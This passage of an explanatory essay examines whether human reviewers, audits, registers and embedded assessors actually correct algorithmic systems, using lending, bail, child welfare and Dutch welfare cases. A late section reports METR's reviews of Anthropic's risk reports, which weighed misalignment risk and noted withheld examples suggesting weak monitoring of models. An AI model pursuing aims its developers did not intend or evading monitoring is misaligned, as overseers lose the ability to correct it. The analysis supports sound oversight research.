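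Pointing out what is unusual about a case also helps. In the apartment experiments, a short note about the odd layout removed most of the harm from showing the formula. The lender's screen could likewise flag a missed payment that contradicts a bank statement, if the software can read both. Asking officers to form their own view before they see the score may help for the same reason.

Explanations can also help people decide which cases to handle themselves. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of apartments, and 200 finance and insurance professionals had to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, whose answer they didn't see until the end of the experiment. Some participants, chosen at random, first saw how the AI generally weighed its inputs.

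The professionals who saw this judged their own ability more accurately, delegated more often and chose better which cases to delegate. This happened mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made overconfident people less sure of themselves. For example, a loan officer who learned that the system gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new customer might realise that their own judgement of new customers is unreliable.

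This is good evidence that explanations can benefit professionals, but it concerns the division of work rather than the review of outputs. Participants could not catch the AI's errors because they had to decide before they saw its answer. In a review, greater doubt about their own judgement could even do harm if it made officers defer to the system when they were right.

### Lay participants and artificial tasks

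The experiments differ from real oversight. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and about a third of the studies used a simulated AI system. All 370 results that Berger and colleagues reanalysed came from laboratory or online settings, where people had only one task.

Real reviewers know more, and their mistakes have real consequences, so they may read explanations more carefully. But they also have queues, targets and other duties, which the experiments leave out. The studies may therefore understate or overstate how useful explanations are at work. Results from clinicians and neurosurgeons suggest that expertise alone does not solve the problem, although the clinicians also judged written cases rather than their own patients.

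A more important limitation for the refused applicant is that Cau and Spano's participants had no bank statements to check the loan details against. They predicted repayment using those details, information from the AI and, in some groups, an explanation. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that explanations help people improve on a system's predictions, but they provide much less evidence about whether an explanation can help an officer find a false entry. To test this, a lender could plant false entries in test files, give every officer the matching bank statements, and show explanations to only half of the officers.

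## Do reviewers intervene when they should?

Suppose the lender's system makes 10,000 decisions and 200 are wrong. An officer reviews all 10,000, correcting 60% of the wrong decisions and overturning 5% of the right ones. The officer fixes 120 errors but creates 490 new ones (5% of 9,800). With the 80 errors the officer missed, the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 570.

Review reduces errors here only if the officer overturns fewer than 120 of the 9,800 right decisions, or about 1.2%. In general, it helps when:

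share of right decisions overturned < share of wrong decisions caught × (wrong decisions ÷ right decisions)

The same officer would be useful with a worse system. If 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the officer would correct 1,200 of them and wrongly change 400 correct ones, so total errors would fall to 1,200.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. With 200 errors, the officer would still do more good than harm if leaving an old error in place were more than about four times as bad as creating a new one (490 ÷ 120).

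### Sensitivity and the threshold for acting

Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, separates two things that determine these results. Sensitivity is how well the officer can tell wrong decisions from right ones. The threshold is how much evidence the officer wants before overturning one. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(share of wrong decisions overturned) − z(share of right decisions overturned)

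Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For this officer, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. An officer who overturned right and wrong decisions at the same rate would score 0.

If the officer's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong decisions, the formula also predicts what a different threshold would do:

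| Officer | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% (120) | 5% (490) | 570 |
| Same sensitivity, wants more evidence | 33% (67) | 1% (98) | 231 |
| Same sensitivity, best possible threshold | 13.5% (27) | 0.135% (13) | 186 |
| Higher sensitivity (d′ = 3) | 60% (120) | 0.3% (29) | 109 |

Even with the best possible threshold, which lets almost every decision stand, the first officer removes only 14 of the 200 errors. A low override rate can therefore be the right response to a system that rarely errs. To remove many more errors, the officer has to become better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones, for example by getting evidence that the system lacks. Gaube and colleagues list things that make cues harder to notice, including badly designed screens, too little time and gaps in training.

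Recommendations can also change the threshold reviewers apply when deciding. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) note that people may treat a recommendation as the default and see deviating from it as risky, like a doctor who fears the consequences of departing from the recommended procedure. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the recommendation making a lenient decision less risky for the judge.

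All of these calculations need a known right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male candidates. This may be unfair under the provider's definition of fairness, but the reviewer or a supervisor may have to decide whether it really is. If they disagree, nobody can say whether leaving the result alone was a mistake.

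### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Experiments have found that people sometimes rely too much on automated advice and sometimes too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews both mistakes. Relying too much, known as automation bias, leads people to miss problems the system did not flag (errors of omission) and to act on wrong advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission). Pilots in highly automated cockpits, for instance, tend to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, while having to answer to others for one's decisions reduces it.

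Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if the system is more accurate than a person. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) connect relying on a system too much or too little to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, which called these mistakes misuse and disuse of automation.

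De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task affects whether automation bias or algorithm aversion is more likely. Most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasting, where everyone is sometimes wrong. A loan officer does both, because checking a payment record is like diagnosis and predicting repayment is forecasting.

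### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The largest experiment on hiring and lending professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers would resist a discriminatory AI system and follow a fair one.

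They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and could return any amount to the lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model: "generic" models, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and "fair" models, which used neither.

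In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if the applicants they chose did more sums or repaid more of the loan. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to use a fair model and 477 to use a generic one. Those with AI saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers also told them whether relying on their model might lead them to discriminate.

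The professionals followed the two kinds of AI equally often. Even when the AI favoured one applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, they favoured men instead and also discriminated against Italians. The AI's influence was weak, but it changed who got chosen.

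The Centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the AI recommended:

| Help | Sums by chosen applicants | Sums by recommended applicants | Units repaid by chosen applicants | Units repaid by recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59.1 | – | 109.1 | – |
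| Fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

The professionals working without AI did no better than chance, and having AI did not improve their choices. They would have earned more by following either model. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on.

The design also gave the professionals little chance to add anything. The researchers deliberately limited the models to information the professionals could also see, and the professionals had no phone call, reference or bank statement that the AI lacked. The experiment shows how people do when they try to improve on a prediction using the same data, which Bainbridge had called an impossible task. It did not test whether they could find a false record. A warning about discrimination did not make them follow a system less.

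### How the Centre described the result

The Centre's own summaries of the experiment give different impressions. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, March 2024) said that reviewers "largely ignored AI advice" and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) said that they were "just as likely to follow" advice whether or not the AI was fair. The second wording could suggest that professionals deferred to biased AI. The research paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that reviewers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

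The two statements are compatible, because the professionals followed both kinds of AI equally rarely. The claim about discriminatory preferences is harder to support. People who said they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, but this tendency was equally strong whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. The advice therefore neither reduced nor increased their discrimination.

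In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, some said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well and asked for guidance on when to override.

### Child welfare workers who caught faulty scores

In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave workers on its child welfare hotline a tool that rated each reported family's risk from 1 to 20. If a family scored 18 or more for the risk that a child would be removed from home, workers could skip an investigation only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, often by returning zeros from its databases, so some families' scores had been too high or too low.

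De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident to test whether the workers had followed the wrong scores. Workers sent an investigator to 66% of all cases the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, but to only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The difference was larger where the tool underestimated the risk. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose real score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After these investigations, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose risk had been underestimated and only 15% of the others.

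The workers may not have known that the scores were wrong. They could also hear the call and look at the original records, so they may have formed their own view of the family. They were less successful with scores that were too high, except in the top range. The researchers recalculated the correct scores later, when some information about the families had changed, although they think these changes mattered less than the fault itself.

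This is the real case most like the refused loan, because the model was working but had false data, and the reviewer could find the correct information elsewhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that many workers had learned to make these decisions before they had the tool. New workers might not do as well.

A randomised trial elsewhere in the United States also found benefits. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) gave child protection teams access to a risk score for some families but not others, with a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in the group with the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest the score led them to pay more attention to recent changes in a family's circumstances.

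Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done by itself. This estimate is less certain than the finding that injuries fell, because legal and practical constraints prevented the study from including a group in which the algorithm decided alone.

### Judges and managers who made things worse

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found the opposite in a large city on the US east coast. Bail judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and by law they must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. The judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain the defendant in 18% of cases.

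A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge is good at predicting it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. In signal detection terms, this separates the judge's sensitivity (how well they predict misconduct) from their threshold (how readily they release people). Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the paper estimates this from the nearly random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

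When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have. Nearly 70% could have reduced misconduct by tossing a coin instead. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also relied too much on an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to misconduct.

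Employers have had similar results. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, using the test increased new employees' average tenure by about 15%. But managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. Tenure is only one sign of a good hire, and managers might have had other aims.

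These findings are compatible with the evidence from Allegheny County, where workers did better than a faulty score, whereas most of the judges did worse than a score that worked. The hotline workers also had the call and the original records, while the judges usually decided from a short report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report did contain facts that the algorithm hadn't used, but only a minority of judges used them well, so extra information is not enough if reviewers don't know which of it matters.

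### When person and AI beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

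| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The AI was wrong in 27% of cases in both tasks, so people had many errors to correct. With a system that errs in only 2% of cases, like the lender's, even good reviewers can help much less.

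Better AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

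This is a reason for the lender to divide the work. The system could predict repayment, and officers could check the records that the prediction relies on.

### Making reviewers think before they accept

An officer who assesses an application before seeing the score cannot just copy that score. In the apartment experiments described earlier, people who first estimated the prices themselves were better at correcting the model's mistakes.

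However, the officer's first view may be less accurate than the system's. Suppose the officer is wrong about 12% of applications, the system is wrong about 2%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 1,352 of 10,000 files:

- The system is wrong and the officer is right on 176 (88% of 200).
- The officer is wrong and the system is right on 1,176 (12% of 9,800).

The officer is right in only 13% of these disagreements, so a disagreement is a good reason to look for more evidence before overriding the system. The lender also has to pay someone to assess every file in full, which uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

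Judging first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must stop and think before continuing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which such measures reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective measures frustrating or complicated.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested cognitive forcing on plans written by AI. They gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, for which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

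Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the question about changing a step brought no further benefit and may have done harm, yet people thought that question was more helpful. A lender that chose between such prompts by asking its officers which they liked could easily pick the less effective one.

### Planted errors and feedback

The lender could plant errors in test files, as the EDPS recommends. But with only 50 such files, a detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

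The share of right decisions that officers overturn is harder to measure. In the opening example, it has to stay below 1.2%. To measure a rate that low to within half a percentage point, the lender would need about 1,800 decisions it knows are right. Confirming them would take about 150 hours if each one took five minutes.

Planting many errors might also lower officers' threshold for overturning decisions. Officers who come to expect errors in a tenth of their files will need less evidence to overturn a decision, and may overturn more correct decisions when they return to ordinary work. The lender can reduce this risk by keeping planted errors rare and telling officers how many correct decisions they overturned.

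Sterz and colleagues note that the benefits of training and confidence scores both seem inconsistent. Practice alone may not help either. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted the AI Act, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds. The article calls for randomised trials of human oversight before high-risk systems go into use.

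The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggested that feedback on outcomes is more promising when people also get explanations. But the bail study shows that vivid single cases can mislead. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, and their decisions did not become measurably more accurate. A loan officer who hears about one dramatic default could react similarly, so figures on all of an officer's overrides would be safer feedback than memorable stories.

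### Fewer cases and clear grounds for override

Reviewers can do more good if they see fewer files and more of those files contain errors. Suppose the lender picks out 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions, and these include 120 of the 200 errors. The officer from the opening example, with the same 60% and 5%, would then get these results:

| | All 10,000 decisions | 1,000 selected decisions |
|---|---|---|
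| Errors corrected | 120 | 72 |
| New errors created | 490 | 44 |
| Errors left in all 10,000 decisions | 570 | 172 |

Review now reduces errors, although the officer is no better at the job. With a tenth of the files, the officer could also spend ten times as long on each one, which might improve sensitivity. But nobody looks at the other 80 errors, and the benefit depends on selecting cases well, for example with the deferral rules described earlier.

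Clear grounds for override could reduce how often officers overturn correct decisions. The lender might tell officers to override a refusal if a document contradicts a record that decided the case, but not because they feel differently about whether the applicant will repay. This rule would help the refused applicant, whose bank statement contradicts the payment record. It would fail someone whose circumstances the lender did not foresee, so officers would still need a way to refer unusual cases to somebody else.

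Requiring a supervisor's approval is a cruder measure, because it discourages good overrides along with bad ones. In Allegheny County, workers still declined to investigate about a third of the cases that required approval, and did so more often when the flag was wrong. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many more wrong flags they would have rejected without the approval requirement.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy suits every reviewer, because the best judges improve decisions by overriding the algorithm but most do not. A lender could give more freedom to loan officers whose past overrides have proved right, though it would need enough checked cases to distinguish skill from luck.

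### Letting people adjust the model

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who had earlier described algorithm aversion, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise this later work as showing that people will knowingly give up some accuracy for some control over the output.

Greater acceptance can still improve accuracy if people would otherwise reject the model. Suppose officers have to estimate how much of a loan an applicant will repay. The model's estimates are off by 20 points on average, and the officers' own estimates by 30. When officers adjust the model's estimates, they make them slightly worse, and the average error is 22. If the chance to adjust raises the share of officers who use the model from 50% to 70%, the average errors are:

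- Without adjustment: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25
- With adjustment: 0.7 × 22 + 0.3 × 30 = 24.4

The adjustments make the forecasts less accurate, but the lender's average error still falls slightly because fewer officers ignore the model. If every officer had to use the model, allowing adjustments would have no such benefit and would raise the average error from 20 to 22. Adjusting a forecast also differs from correcting a record. An officer who raises a score by a few points because an applicant seems reliable is making another prediction, while one who deletes a missed payment recorded by mistake gives the model better data.

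## Do registers, assessments and audits lead to corrections?

A loan officer who overrides a refusal corrects one decision. Registers, impact assessments and audits are supposed to correct more than that by showing other people that a system is faulty. Each tool should be judged by whether anyone then changed the system or stopped using it.

Controlled evidence on whether registers, assessments and audits lead to corrections is scarce. Researchers can't easily assign audits to government agencies at random, as they can assign explanations to participants in an experiment. Most of the evidence comes from compliance checks and individual cases. The best-documented cases tend to be those that ended in a scandal or a newspaper investigation, so they show how a tool worked or failed, but not how often.

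### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

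Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

That is less than 5% of the employers, but it isn't a compliance rate, because nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applies to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges this for itself, and one that decides its recruiters give the score and an interview equal weight doesn't have to publish an audit. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation can avoid a safeguard by saying that a human reviewer is involved.

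In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it. When the state's auditors tested the city's hotline, three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

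Neither study measured whether employers dropped or repaired a tool after a bad result, and some may have done so quietly. But the law did not require anyone to act on a low ratio, and the department that could fine employers for not publishing an audit rarely looked for violations.

### What public registers leave out

A register can lead to corrections only in the systems it lists. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their use of AI, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% of these were in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

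The Dutch register has since passed 1,000 entries, but these include entries from municipalities and many simple algorithms that are not AI. The total doesn't show what share of the systems in use is registered, because nobody keeps a full list of those systems. The Court of Audit could calculate a share only because it had asked each organisation directly.

The UK made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in the register. An earlier survey by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that 37% of 87 government bodies used AI, typically for one or two purposes.

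Organisations write their own entries and decide which systems qualify, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing entry means that an agency has no such system, considers its system out of scope, or hasn't filled in the form. Registers may still help a journalist or lawyer who already suspects a problem, but neither audit traced a correction to an entry.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

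The Dutch tax administration pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed by hand those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about why a score was high. One of the inputs, known to the model's developers but not to the parents, was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

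The officials' reviews did little to protect parents, partly because of the rules the officials had to apply. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the administration demanded the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials who thought it unjust had little power to depart from it.

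Separately from the model, a fraud team investigated childminding agencies. In 2014 the administration stopped the benefits of families who used an agency in Eindhoven, without establishing that each family had done anything wrong. What happened next shows how much several people knew:

- *March 2017.* Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the administration, wrote a memo concluding that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.
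- *August 2017.* The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, published a report on 232 of the families. It called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The Ombudsman cannot order an agency to comply, and the families went on waiting.
- *2018 and 2019.* A lawyer for the parents, two journalists and two members of parliament kept demanding documents. Some parents who asked for their own files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.
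- *November 2019.* A committee appointed by the government advised it to compensate the Eindhoven families. Payments to them began soon afterwards.
- *July 2020.* The data protection authority found that the administration's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. The administration had stopped using it as a risk indicator in October 2018.
- *December 2020.* A parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

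The most useful record was Palmen's memo, which identified both the fault and the remedy almost three years before anyone received compensation. But it went to the managers of the organisation it criticised, who could set it aside. The Ombudsman was independent and published findings, but could not enforce them. Officials and ministers had to answer only when parliament questioned them.

An audit of only the risk model's software could have shown that nationality raised people's scores. It would have missed the fraud team's decision that ended the Eindhoven families' benefits and the legal rule that determined the size of their debts.

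### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications city staff should investigate. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw got access to the model and the city's test results and published their account in June 2025.

The developers chose a type of model that people can read and gave it 15 inputs, leaving out nationality and gender. They then tested it on past cases, comparing how often it wrongly flagged people from different groups. It wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though nationality was not an input. The test revealed this difference, which nobody could have found by reading the list of inputs. The developers reweighted the cases in the training data until the difference was small.

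The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients. The council opposed the project, and its members questioned whether the city should treat applicants as suspects at all, a question that a bias test cannot settle. The council had no veto, and the city continued the project.

In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned, but this time the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It also did no better than the caseworkers it was meant to help. The developers reported this to the city's leadership, and the alderman responsible for welfare, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November.

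Smart Check was much easier to stop than the Dutch benefits model. The city had spent several hundred thousand euros, but no department depended on the model yet, and nobody had to admit to years of unlawful decisions. The results also reached someone who had to decide whether to continue, because the pilot was due to end with that decision. After stopping the model, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, a process that may have biases of its own.

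### Assessors inside AI companies

The newest kind of audit covers the companies that develop the most capable AI models. These companies publish reports on the dangers of their own systems, and outsiders usually see only what the companies choose to include. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to material the public could not read.

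One review led to a correction in a written report but not to a change in any model. Anthropic's report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which would give readers a better idea of how weak the survey was.

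A review of the next report, from August, shows more directly why access matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

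The internal version of the report contained examples that the public version left out. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public now knows that such examples exist, but not what they are. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it, and did neither.

These three reviewers did not yet have the access that Anthropic announced the same month in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under that arrangement, six METR staff get "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

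Even narrow redactions can remove a lot of important evidence. In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, after seeing extensive private data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions had affected them.

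METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

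### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI followed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published their terms in some detail, Apollo partly in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Their limits differ from those at Anthropic:

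| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed questions | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Non-public information, and any result about models used only inside OpenAI |
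| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She says outsiders find out what they have missed through colleagues' remarks. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

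Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow it to publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule about internal models is probably the most serious restriction on Transluce. A company's staff often use its newest models before anyone else sees them, and the public would not hear from Transluce about a fault found at that stage. However, Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the authority to halt a model's release.

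*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This delay gives the company a reason to make repairs quickly, and publishing a security flaw that anyone could still exploit would be irresponsible. But unless the report also describes the original fault, readers will learn only that the system now works properly.

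### Can a company's guest be a check on it?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Critics describe the limits on METR's independence fairly, but its reviews were still frank. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" when the company could have blocked publication. METR's three reviews don't show that it would be as frank about something that threatened the company's business. Funding could also become a problem. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded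 evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Anthropic has compared its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR can inform the public, and the public or a government may then pressure Anthropic, but METR can't compel the company to act.

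### What the tools that worked had in common

Records led to action when the person who wrote them had access to the relevant facts and was independent enough to report them, somebody had to respond, and the records reached someone with the power to stop the system.

| Tool | Access to the facts | Independence | Duty to respond | Power to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring audits | Yes, where an audit took place | Partial | No | Only the employer | No known effect on the tools |
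| Palmen's memo | Yes | No | No | Yes, but managers did not use it | Ignored |
| Dutch Ombudsman's report | Yes | Yes | Weak | No | Families waited two more years |
| Dutch parliamentary inquiry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The government resigned |
| Amsterdam's pilot | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | The city stopped the model |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Extensive | Disputed | No | Only Anthropic | Criticism published, revision of one report expected |

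Every case in the table involved access, but access alone was never enough to bring about a correction. Independence seems to matter most when an organisation has something to lose. Amsterdam's developers tested their own model and reported the bad results, since the city had set up the pilot to find out whether the model worked. An insider's memo achieved nothing at the Dutch tax administration, which would have had to admit that it had wronged hundreds of families.

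The tools most often lack the last two conditions, which are easy to add on paper. The lender could require a written reply to every audit finding within 30 days and name a manager who must suspend the address penalty if the reply is inadequate. An outside body would still have to check that the manager suspended it, because the lender loses money when it suspends a profitable rule. Six cases can't prove that these four conditions are sufficient, but they suggest that adding another register or report will change little if its readers are free to ignore it.

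## Can people review language models and AI agents?

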